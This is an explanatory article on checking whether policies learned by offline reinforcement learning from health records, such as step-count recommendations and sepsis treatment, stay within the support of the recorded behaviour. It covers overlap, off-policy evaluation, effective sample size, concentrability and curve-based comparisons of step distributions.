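# Checking whether a policy learned from past health data stays within the behaviour it was learned from

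## Learning recommendations from past records, and what it means to stay within them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Usually, a program acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its rule for acting until the long-run results stop improving. Offline reinforcement learning derives this rule from a fixed set of past records, without trying anything new. Health researchers have applied it to chemotherapy, insulin, ventilator settings and fluid doses in sepsis, and more recently to everyday behaviour such as walking. The result is a recommendation for each person at each decision, usually with an estimate of how much good it would do.

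The records contain only what people did. If the rule recommends something that hardly anyone in the records did, its estimated benefit comes from a model's extrapolation, which may be badly wrong. Researchers therefore use several methods to compare the rule's recommendations with the records.

*Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that learns to recommend step counts from the Fitbit data and health records of volunteers in All of Us, a large American research programme. It makes one decision per 90-day period. The *state* is the information it uses about a person for each decision, which consists of blood glucose, body mass index, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, sex and age. The *action* is the person's whole distribution of daily steps over the next 90 days, so it includes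 how much step counts vary between quiet and busy days as well as their average. The *reward* is a score that falls when the person's measurements lie in ranges associated with higher mortality. It also penalises very high step counts so that the programme does not recommend absurd ones.

A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to a set of actions with probabilities. The *learned policy* is the rule the algorithm produces. The *behaviour policy* is how clinicians, or the people studied, made the recorded decisions. In the step-count case nobody prescribed anything, so the behaviour policy is how much people with a given glucose level, weight, blood pressure, sex and age walked.

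### Why researchers make do with records

Learning a treatment policy by trial and error would expose patients to its mistakes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, point out that clinicians would find it hard to treat a patient even with a fully trained policy, and that using a partially trained one is out of the question. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, add that only a formal trial could justify the risk of letting an algorithm explore potentially harmful treatments. Such trials are rare. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, published between 2016 and 2026, three tested the policy prospectively in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

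Experimenting with walking advice is less risky than experimenting with insulin. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that mobile-health programmes can sometimes randomise quickly where a high-risk treatment could not, and a step-count app could certainly vary its messages. Lin and colleagues still regard trial and error as usually infeasible for ethical reasons. A programme that makes one decision every 90 days would also need years of experiments to learn much about long-run health.

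The behaviour policy behind past health records is usually unknown. A hospital record shows the dose a patient received, but not how likely the doctor was to choose a different dose. Comparing policies requires that probability, so researchers have to estimate it. The sepsis study *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) used a nearest-neighbours model, which finds the recorded states most similar to a patient's and calculates how often clinicians chose each treatment in them. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) instead fitted decision trees, which sort patients into groups with similar treatment probabilities.

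Errors in an estimated behaviour policy carry over to any check that uses it. For instance, if the estimate is based on 20 equally weighted neighbours, the smallest probability above zero is 5%. A treatment that clinicians give to one in a hundred similar patients will then usually have an estimated probability of zero, as if they never gave it.

### Support, overlap and similarity

The *support* of the behaviour policy in a given state is the set of actions it takes there with non-zero probability. Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the same probability under the learned policy. The learned policy stays within support if

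$$\beta(a \mid s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

We can observe only the part of the full support that appears in the data, called the *empirical support*. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a small threshold instead of zero because a model makes large errors on actions that barely appear in the records. Zhao observes that even millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

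The corresponding condition for evaluation is *overlap*, also called positivity. Every action the analyst wants to evaluate in a given state must have had a real chance of being taken in that state. The condition covers only those actions. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) uses the example of a rule that gives women 5 g of a drug and men 3 g. Evaluating that rule requires some women to have had a chance of receiving 5 g and some men a chance of receiving 3 g, but it doesn't require any man to have had a chance of receiving 5 g.

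Overlap can fail because an action was impossible, for example because a treatment was contraindicated or illegal, or because the action was possible but the data contain few or no cases of it. Ring and Schomaker suspect that strict impossibility is very rare in practice, since patients and doctors don't always follow the rules. They also point out that for continuous actions, such as doses or step counts, a finite dataset has no observations at almost every exact value, so overlap fails nearly everywhere if the analyst insists on exact matches. The analyst has to decide how close a recorded action must be to count, and how many close ones are enough. These choices are unavoidable when the action is a whole distribution of daily steps, because no two people have exactly the same one.

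*Distributional mismatch* is a difference between the actions the learned policy recommends and those the behaviour policy took. A large mismatch is not the same as a departure from support. Suppose that among people in a certain state, 90% average about 5,000 steps a day and 10% average about 9,000. A policy that recommends 9,000 to all of them has a large mismatch but stays within support. Another policy might copy the observed proportions almost perfectly but recommend 25,000 steps to one person in a hundred, which nobody in that state has ever walked. That policy is outside support, even though its mismatch is tiny by most measures.

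Algorithm designers face the same distinction when they decide how tightly to tie a learned policy to the data. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the options on a single scale. Their policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\,\beta(a \mid s)^{\lambda/\alpha},$$

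where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated long-run reward of an action, $\alpha$ sets how sharply the policy favours higher values, and $\lambda$ sets how much past popularity counts. Go back to the people who walk 5,000 or 9,000 steps, and say the exponential term favours 9,000 by three to one. With $\lambda = 0$ popularity drops out (unsupported actions stay excluded) and the policy picks 9,000 steps 75% of the time. With $\lambda = \alpha$ that falls to 25%, and with $\lambda = 2\alpha$ to under 4%. All of these policies are within support. The last has more or less gone back to copying what most people do.

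Copying past behaviour is harmless if most people already do well. Gao and colleagues built a small grid task to show what happens when they don't. An agent has to follow a zigzag path to a goal, and the behaviour policy becomes less likely to choose the right move as the goal gets nearer. An algorithm that penalised divergence from the behaviour policy learned the same decline. A looser algorithm did well while the right move was fairly common, but failed where poor moves dominated the data. Gao and colleagues conclude that a constraint should keep a policy inside the behaviour policy's support and let it choose freely among the actions there. The boundary of the support then has to be estimated accurately, because an action just inside it gets no penalty and one just outside gets the full penalty.

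Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, and a policy must sometimes depart from the recorded behaviour to improve on it. A check that rewarded only closeness to that behaviour would therefore give its highest score to a policy that changed nothing. Consistent with this need to depart from the records, *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a retrospective study of hospital patients, found that the estimated improvement was especially large for the patients on whom the learned policy and the clinicians differed most. The records are also likely to contain fewer direct precedents for treating those patients as the policy recommends.

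Support also depends on the state. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) treats an action as out-of-distribution if the behaviour policy does not choose it in that state, even if it appears elsewhere in the dataset. A *marginal comparison* pools all recommended actions and all observed actions across states, so a plan of 14,000 steps a day for a frail 80-year-old can pass because fit 30-year-olds often walk that much. A *conditional comparison* checks each recommendation against what people in similar states did.

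### Where the recommendations lead

Even a careful conditional comparison covers only the states in the records. Following a policy will change people's states, and the records may not contain the new ones.

A heavy 70-year-old with high glucose might be advised to walk 9,000 steps a day. Plenty of similar people in the data walked that much, so the recommendation is within support. A year later, the same person might have lost a lot of weight and have low blood pressure, but still have high glucose. Perhaps nobody of that age in the data had that combination. The programme will still issue a recommendation, and comparing recommended actions with recorded ones in the recorded states could not have flagged it, because this state was not among them.

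Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, use two ratios to separate the two problems. The first, $\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$, is how often the learned policy takes an action in a state relative to how often the behaviour policy did. The second is how often the learned policy would visit a state relative to how often the behaviour policy visited it. In the simplest setting, with finitely many states and actions, their error guarantees for evaluating a policy require both ratios to be finite. Plots of recommended against recorded actions give information about only the first ratio.

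State mismatch has several sources. An unsupported action can put a person in an unfamiliar state, but so can bad luck after a well-supported action, and a new clinic's patients may be unlike any in the data from the start. Frost and colleagues describe how errors can compound, because an error takes the policy into an unfamiliar state, where further errors are more likely. For validation, Zhao concludes that a model has to be accurate in the states people reach after the new policy has changed their actions. Accuracy in the old states isn't enough to show this.

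A policy can also be poorly supported over time, even when every state is familiar. If one person in ten takes the recommended action in each 90-day period, and the choices are independent given the state, then only one in 10,000 follows the recommendations for a full year. Each recommended action is well within support, but almost no one in the data followed the whole sequence. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) lists such extremely rare treatment paths, along with near-deterministic treatment rules, as the forms that overlap failures take in practice.

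### Estimating what an untried policy would achieve

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. Most methods reweight the records or fit a model of value, and some combine the two.

Reweighting, or importance sampling, gives more weight to records of behaviour close to what the learned policy would have recommended. For example, 100 people might be in the state described earlier, of whom 90 walked about 5,000 steps and ten about 9,000. To evaluate a policy that recommends 9,000 to everyone, the analyst gives each of the ten a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$ and drops the other 90. The estimate is correct on average but depends on only ten people, so one unusual outcome among them changes it a lot. Analysts express this loss of information as an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give as much information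 as the reweighted data. Over several periods, the analyst multiplies each person's weights together, and the estimate can become too erratic to use.

Value models keep all the records. The common one in health research is *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which fits a model of long-run reward for a fixed policy. The model takes a state and an action and predicts the total reward from taking that action now and following the learned policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The fitting goes in rounds:

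1. In the first round the model learns to predict only the immediate reward in each record.
2. In the next round the analyst takes each record's reward and adds the discounted value that the current model gives to the person's next state, on the assumption that the person follows the learned policy from there.
3. The analyst refits the model to these new totals and repeats the process many times, then averages the predictions over people's starting states.

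FQE suits the step-count programme because the programme's actions are curves, which generally have no probability density from which to compute weights. Its weak point is that only the reward and the next state come from the records, while the model estimates the value of following the learned policy from that state. If nobody in a similar state did what the policy recommends, the model extrapolates, and later rounds build on the result. Matsson and colleagues note that a mismatch between the learned policy and the recorded behaviour hurts both approaches, by making the weights unstable in weighting methods and by causing extrapolation in FQE. The extrapolation is harder to notice because FQE returns smooth, plausible estimates whether or not any data support them.

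Before anyone acts on a recommendation, someone has to check whether the past records support its estimated benefit. For that, enough people in states like this one, and in the states the policy would lead to, must have done something close enough to what the policy recommends.

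## What theory and simulations say about recommendations outside the data

Fitted Q-evaluation takes a policy as given and estimates its value. Many of the algorithms that produce policies do nearly the same calculation, except that they choose the actions as they go. In each round the algorithm compares the value model's estimates for all possible actions in a person's next state and uses the highest. For a record in which someone in state $s$ took action $a$, earned reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$, the model's new training target is

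$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1, and $y$ is the Bellman target. The maximum is taken over every action $a'$, including actions that nobody has taken in a state like $s'$, and for those $Q$ is only a guess. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

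### How one wrong guess spreads

Suppose the value model overrates a plan of 20,000 steps a day for people with high glucose and low blood pressure. Nobody in that state walked so much, so no record contradicts the estimate. The plan has the highest estimated value because the model overrates it, and training uses that value to set the target for every record that leads into that state. These targets are too high, so the model comes to overrate whatever those people did beforehand. In the next round, the error spreads to the decision before that. The finished policy recommends 20,000 steps to people in that state, and at earlier decisions it favours whatever leads to it.

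A stylised case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let every reward be zero, so that every action is truly worth 0. In each state there are ten untried actions, and the model's estimate for each is off by an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first round passes $0.9 \times 1.54 \approx 1.39$ back to the preceding state. If the model carries that inflation over to the untried actions there and adds fresh errors of the same size, the next round passes back $0.9 \times (1.39 + 1.54) \approx 2.63$. The bias $b$ stops growing when $b = 0.9\,(b + 1.54)$, which gives

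$$b = \frac{0.9 \times 1.54}{0.1} \approx 13.9.$$

So errors with a typical size of 1 have become a bias of nearly 14.

Unlike in this calculation, a real model's errors on similar actions tend to be alike, which lowers the maximum, and the model doesn't draw fresh errors in every round. Still, the calculation shows that taking the highest estimate causes the bias. Averaging the ten estimates would have produced no bias. Fitted Q-evaluation is safer in this respect because it follows a fixed policy. But an algorithm usually chose that policy by maximising estimates from the same records, and a second model that extrapolates in a similar way may repeat the errors that led to that choice.

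Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect with a simulated one-legged robot and a standard algorithm of the time, DDPG. In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned from identical data, but only one controlled the robot while the data accumulated. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon drifted towards actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit. With a fixed set of records, nothing corrects such errors, whereas a program that can act would try an overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate.

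The same thing can happen with patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Such patients nearly always get aggressive treatment and often die anyway. The records therefore showed poor results for aggressive treatment and almost no results for minimal treatment, and the model rated minimal treatment higher. The model also gave the learned policy an impossible overall value of about 70, on a scale where the physicians scored about 30 and a score of 50 would have meant that no patient died.

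### Importance ratios and effective sample size

Reweighting avoids this kind of extrapolation because it uses only outcomes that occurred. For patient $i$ with decisions $t = 1, \dots, H$, the weight is a product of *importance ratios*, one per decision:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}{\beta(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}.$$

The usual formula for the effective sample size, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

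$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. In the earlier case of 100 walkers, where ten had a weight of 10 and the rest had a weight of zero, it is $100^2 / (10 \times 10^2) = 10$.

The number of usable records falls quickly as the sequence of decisions gets longer. Suppose 1,000 patients each have ten decisions, and the learned policy is *deterministic*, meaning it recommends exactly one action per state. A patient keeps a non-zero weight only if the clinician's choice matched the recommendation all ten times. If the clinician makes the recommended choice with probability 0.8 at each decision, $1{,}000 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 107$ patients remain, compared with about one if the probability is 0.5.

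| Chance of a match at each decision | Patients left after 10 decisions | Patients left after 20 decisions | Weight of each after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 599 | 358 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 349 | 122 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 107 | 12 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

Even in the bottom row, half of the clinicians' choices agree with the policy at each step.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that if no single importance ratio exceeds $C$, the error of the reweighted estimate is at most of order $\sqrt{C^H / n}$ for $n$ patients with $H$ decisions each. Because $H$ is in the exponent, data from more patients helps very little unless the learned policy stays close to the behaviour policy.

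Sepsis records give results much like those in the table. Gottesman and colleagues tested their policy on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 of them had a non-zero weight. (This count is an upper limit on Kish's ESS, which also falls when the weights are unequal.) Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, against 13 for the whole group, because a short stay has fewer decisions on which the policy and the physicians can disagree. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common treatment left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reported an ESS of 1.9 out of 500, with one patient carrying two-thirds of the total weight.

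Lee et al. correctly add that this ESS is distinct from the sample size behind fitted Q-evaluation. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with a problem that has one state and two actions, where the recorded decisions were made by coin flip. Even a modest dataset contains plenty of examples of both actions, so a value model can evaluate any policy well. Reweighting, however, needs whole matching sequences, which become exponentially rarer as the sequences get longer. When the ESS is tiny, the records may therefore still be informative, but the analyst has to rely on the value model and on the assumption that the recorded state contains everything relevant about a patient's past.

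*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two approaches by using weighted records to correct a value model. Their accuracy still depends on the ESS (*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, 2021). In the sepsis study, a weighted doubly robust estimate put the learned policy ahead of the physicians, but it retained some of the value model's overestimation. When a method used weights alone, the policy's lead could not be distinguished from noise.

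### Why never treating anyone can score well

A fairly large ESS can also be misleading. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 100 are critically ill, and doctors treat half of the mild cases and all of the critical ones. Mortality is 5% among the mildly ill, treated or not, and 40% among the critically ill, so it is 8.5% overall. Under a policy of never treating anyone, the 450 untreated mild patients each get a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$ and everyone else gets zero, which gives a weighted average mortality of 5%. The policy seems to prevent two in five deaths, with an ESS of 450, even though the records contain no critically ill patients who went untreated.

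The problem is a lack of overlap, which the ESS can't detect because its formula uses only the patients present in the data. The average weight can reveal the problem, since it should be close to 1. Here it is 0.9, and the missing 0.1 corresponds to the critically ill patients. Analysts usually prefer weighted versions of importance sampling because their estimates are less erratic, but these versions divide by the sum of the weights, which hides the shortfall. The average is therefore worth checking before that division.

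Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen in data from real patients. Under one weighted estimator, never giving fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) appeared to beat every other policy, including the physicians' own, because the untreated patients were at lower risk.

They found a similar flaw in a popular plot of mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. For the learned policy the plot was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. A random policy and a policy of never treating gave the same shape, so it is weak evidence for the learned policy. For vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, nearly any policy would have produced the U with the doses grouped as they were.

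### Concentrability

Theorists describe coverage in a way that doesn't require whole sequences to match. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be how often a policy $\pi$ would bring people into state $s$ and take action $a$ there, and let $d^{\beta}(s,a)$ be the same frequency under the behaviour policy. *Concentrability* is a bound on their ratio:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)} < \infty.$$

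The ratio is the product of the state ratio and the action ratio from the previous section. If 10% of people in some state walk 9,000 steps and the policy recommends 9,000 to all of them, the action ratio is 10. If the policy also brings people into that state three times as often as before, the combined ratio is 30. If the policy leads to even one combination of state and action that the behaviour policy never reaches, $C_\pi$ is infinite.

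Evaluating one policy requires data that cover that policy. An algorithm that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated value needs much broader coverage, because any policy might be chosen if its value is overestimated by chance. The classical guarantees for such algorithms therefore require a coverage bound that holds for all policies at once. Few health datasets could meet this requirement, since it includes policies no doctor would consider.

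*Pessimistic* methods need less. They rank policies by a cautious lower estimate of value, $L(\pi)$, which subtracts more where the data are thin. Suppose that $L(\pi)$ never exceeds the true value $V(\pi)$, and that the records cover some good policy $\pi^*$ well enough for $L(\pi^*)$ to fall short of its true value by at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest lower estimate, so

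$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - \varepsilon.$$

A pessimistic method doesn't require the data to cover every possible policy, because it ranks options by the low end of each estimate's range. For example, say the estimate for 9,000 steps is 8, give or take 0.5, and the estimate for 20,000 steps is 12, give or take 9. Plain maximisation compares 8 with 12 and chooses 20,000 steps, while a pessimistic method compares 7.5 with 3 and chooses 9,000.

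Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, worked out how well such a method does. With $S$ states and $N$ records, its shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C_{\pi^*}}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Put in 100 states, a concentrability of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1 so that total value lies between 0 and 10. Getting the shortfall down to 1 would then take about 100 million records. Their lower limit, which no method can beat in the worst case, still implies nearly a million. Constants could change both figures a lot, and real problems are usually kinder than the worst case. But the formula can't certify a policy learned from a typical hospital dataset. Its use is in showing which kind of coverage matters.

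Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that, for a single decision, choosing the most common action beats the pessimistic method if the best action makes up more than half of the records. The error from copying then shrinks exponentially as records accumulate, so copying is hard to improve on where most doctors already choose the best action.

The chain of inequalities holds only if the lower estimates are below the true values. This is most doubtful for actions outside the data, where the uncertainty estimate is also an extrapolation. The value model also has to be flexible enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) gives an example in which the data cover the best policy, but under weak assumptions about the model the algorithm learns a policy that gets no reward. To know that a learned policy performs well, one needs data on the situations it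 leads to, and covering a better policy doesn't provide them.

Concentrability can't be calculated from a dataset alone because it also depends on which states people would reach under the policy, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find out. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) describe the classical coefficients as hard to interpret for this reason, though they consider the mismatch between the data and the policy easier to quantify when the policy is fixed.

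### Simulations in which the true value is known

Researchers can't measure the error in an estimate of an untried policy's value for real patients, because they don't know the true value, but in a simulator they can compute it exactly. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, did this for four kinds of task: finding a path across a grid, treating a tumour, dispatching vehicles, and treating sepsis in a simulator built from hospital data. They compared six established estimators with their own, InCOPE, a neural network trained in advance on thousands of artificial evaluation problems with known answers.

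The tests of InCOPE isolated the effect of mismatch by changing only the behaviour policy and keeping each task and target policy fixed. Of eight candidate behaviour policies, the one furthest from the target policy was mixed with it in five proportions, from no mismatch to the full distance. At the full distance, InCOPE had a lower average error than all six established methods in all four domains. On the grid and tumour tasks, its advantage became clearer as the mismatch grew.

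Every candidate behaviour policy made 5% of its choices purely at random, so every action had some chance of being taken in every state and, in theory, support never failed. But the sepsis version of this experiment had 48 simulated patients with ten decisions each. With only 480 decisions for 1,200 combinations of patient state and treatment, most combinations can't have appeared in the data.

The main comparison used 6,700 evaluation problems with varying mismatch and small datasets (4 to 160 patients or runs). The table gives the average absolute error for some of the methods. Errors are in each domain's own reward units, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

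| Method | Grid | Tumour | Dispatch | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Simulation from a fitted model | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| InCOPE, trained per domain | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |

Fitted Q-evaluation did worse than weighting in three of the four domains, and its error in the dispatch task was very large. This doesn't show that the method is bad in general, because Yu and colleagues used a simple version that fits each time step separately and gives a value of zero to any combination missing from the data. Those zeros probably caused the large error, since another estimator that fills its gaps with zeros had almost the same error in the dispatch task (13.069). The neural networks in health studies fill gaps with smooth guesses instead. With so little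 data, the result depends heavily on the method's assumptions about the missing combinations.

The sepsis task shows most clearly how poor the estimates can be. Yu and colleagues tried a constant guess, the average value from the practice problems, on a separate set of test problems of the same design. This guess ignores the patient data, and its error was 0.109. All six established methods had larger errors in the main comparison, where the lowest was 0.199.

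Some of InCOPE's accuracy also comes from its practice problems rather than the patient records. When its designers retrained it without any patient data, its error in the sepsis task rose only from 0.072 to 0.093. When they replaced the rewards in the practice problems with random ones, its error in the tumour task rose from 0.66 to 3.83, worse than any established method in the main comparison. Prior knowledge can fill gaps in the data if it is right, but the records alone can't show whether it is. The test tasks are also small, with at most a few dozen states. A programme that prescribes whole distributions of daily steps leaves far more combinations unseen.

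Older simulations mostly looked at how well learned policies perform. In 2019, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that when all the data came from a single behaviour policy, even algorithms designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy. Santos and colleagues varied the data and found that learning went best when the data were both diverse and reasonably close to what the best policy would do, and that neither property was enough by itself.

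### Building caution into training

Since the trouble starts with the maximum over untried actions, an obvious remedy is to change the training so that such actions can't win. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, distinguish methods that hold the policy close to the behaviour policy from methods that reduce the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Four algorithms come up often in health research:

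- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) trains a second model to generate actions like those recorded in a given state, and chooses the highest-valued of these after a small adjustment.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning) adds a penalty during training that pushes down the values of actions the model seems to overrate.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates how good the better recorded actions are from recorded actions alone, so it never needs a value for an action outside the data during training.
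- EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) trains many value models, encourages them to disagree about unfamiliar actions, and uses the lowest estimate.

Both simulations and theory offer good support for this approach. In Fujimoto and colleagues' robot simulations, BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. They also proved that a simplified version, starting from any state in the data, does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof requires a deterministic world, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one record of each step is enough. Patients can respond differently to the same treatment, so a single record gives little idea of what the treatment will do next time.

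Even if caution works, the trained policy is still worth checking, partly because the amount of caution is a setting. BCQ with a wide range of adjustments and many candidate actions turns into ordinary Q-learning, and CQL with a small penalty does much the same. Readers therefore can't tell from the algorithm's name how far a particular policy strays. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), for example, a policy trained with CQL on a stroke registry still had an ESS of only 93.6 out of 44,894 patients.

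Keeping a policy close to recorded behaviour can itself produce recommendations outside the data, even when training works as intended. Chen and colleagues describe how, when the records mix several conflicting behaviour policies, a method that keeps the learned policy close to all of them may settle on an average. For example, if half the doctors in a hospital give 2 units of a drug and the other half give 8, the dose with the smallest average squared distance from the records is 5, which nobody gave.

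Yin and colleagues argue that a real system needs to learn a policy first and then test whether it is good enough. Evaluation can also be cautious. In *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) construct confidence intervals for a policy's value that account for the mismatch between the policy and the data, with a setting that marks down policies far from the data. Even with an interval, a value estimate doesn't show which recommendations lack precedent, so someone has to compare the recommended actions directly with the recorded ones.

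## Density, quantile and log-quantile-density curves: what each comparison can detect

If every action is a single number, such as a drug dose, an analyst can start by comparing a histogram of the recorded doses with one of the recommended doses. In the step-count programme, each action is a distribution of daily steps over 90 days, so the analyst has to compare one collection of distributions with another. The analyst can draw each distribution as one of several kinds of curve, and a difference that is obvious in one kind can be missing from another.

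### From 90 step counts to three curves

Let $x_1, \dots, x_{90}$ be one person's step counts. A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump over each count and adds up the bumps:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{90h}\sum_{i=1}^{90} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and the *bandwidth* $h$ sets its width. The area under $f$ between two step counts estimates the share of days in that range.

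The *cumulative distribution function* $F(x)$ is the share of days with at most $x$ steps. The *quantile function* $Q(t)$ is its inverse, so $Q(0.9)$ is the number of steps that the person doesn't exceed on 90% of days. The *log-quantile-density curve*, or LQD curve, is the natural logarithm of the quantile function's slope:

$$\psi(t) = \log Q'(t) = -\log f(Q(t)), \qquad 0 < t < 1.$$

The two expressions are equal because $F(Q(t)) = t$, and differentiating both sides gives $f(Q(t))\,Q'(t) = 1$.

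The quantile curve's slope measures how quickly the step count rises when the days are sorted from quietest to busiest. For a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, going from the 50th to the 51st percentile adds about 50 steps. The slope there is about $50/0.01 = 5{,}000$, so the LQD curve has a height of $\log 5{,}000 \approx 8.5$. Among the very quiet and very busy days, one percentile covers many more steps, so the LQD curve rises at both ends.

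The log-quantile-density curve can be computed without differentiation. Kokoszka, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting of density functions with an application to cross-sectional and intraday returns*, give a short algorithm that takes the density at a grid of values $x$, adds up the area to the left of each to get $t = F(x)$, and plots $-\log f(x)$ against $t$.

All three curves leave out the order of the days. Someone who rests for 45 days and then walks a lot for 45 has the same curves as someone who alternates.

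### Why analysts transform the density

A density can't be negative, and the area under it must be 1. Ordinary statistical methods add, subtract and rescale curves, which can break these rules. Suppose the average density is a bell curve centred on 10,000 steps at age 50 and on 8,000 at age 60, both with a standard deviation of 2,000. Extending this trend linearly to age 70 gives $2f_{60} - f_{50}$, which is negative at 12,000 steps.

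Averaging densities can also mislead. If one person's daily step counts centre on 8,000 and another's on 14,000, their average density has two peaks, although each person's density has only one. Averaging their quantile functions instead gives a single bell curve centred on 11,000.

Quantile functions are also constrained, because they can never decrease. Petersen and Müller (2016), in *Functional Data Analysis for Density Functions by Transformation to a Hilbert Space*, proposed the LQD curve because it has neither kind of constraint. Its height can be positive or negative, and the area under it can take any value. Lin and colleagues chose it because the fixed area under a density interfered with the smooth spline curves from which their algorithm builds a policy.

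To turn an LQD curve back into a distribution, the analyst needs to know the range of possible values, say from $L$ to $U$. Then

$$Q(t) = L + (U-L)\,\frac{\int_0^t e^{\psi(s)}\,ds}{\int_0^1 e^{\psi(s)}\,ds}.$$

The exponential is always positive, so its integral always rises, and the division makes the result end exactly at $U$. Almost any reasonable curve therefore gives a valid distribution, including one from an algorithm that does not enforce the constraints on densities.

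### Gaps, peaks and smoothing

In *Modeling Probability Density Functions as Data Objects*, Petersen, Zhang and Kokoszka (2021) favour densities for looking at distributions, as opposed to modelling them, because local features are easiest to see in a density. For a check on support, the most important of these features are gaps and separate peaks, but whether they appear depends on the bandwidth.

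A person might walk about 5,000 steps on half of all days and about 11,000 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 1,000 around each. Days of 8,000 steps are rare, and the true density there is 2% of its height at the peaks. Silverman's rule of thumb, a popular way to choose the bandwidth, gives about 1,160 steps for 90 such days. The smoothed density at 8,000 is then 29% of the peak height. If the bandwidth is above about 2,830 steps, the two peaks merge into one centred on 8,000.

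The same thing can happen with doses. In the hospital where half the doctors give 2 units and the other half give 8, a bandwidth above 3 units produces a single peak at 5, a dose nobody gave. A policy that recommended 5 units would then look very well supported.

A gap shows up as a steep stretch on a quantile function and as a spike on an LQD curve. For the person with two kinds of day, the spike should stand 3.8 above the lowest points of the curve. But the analyst calculates the LQD curve from the smoothed density, and smoothing with Silverman's bandwidth reduces the spike to 1.2. Where the density is exactly zero, the slope of the quantile function is infinite, so the R function documented on R-universe for converting a density to an LQD curve accepts only densities that are positive throughout.

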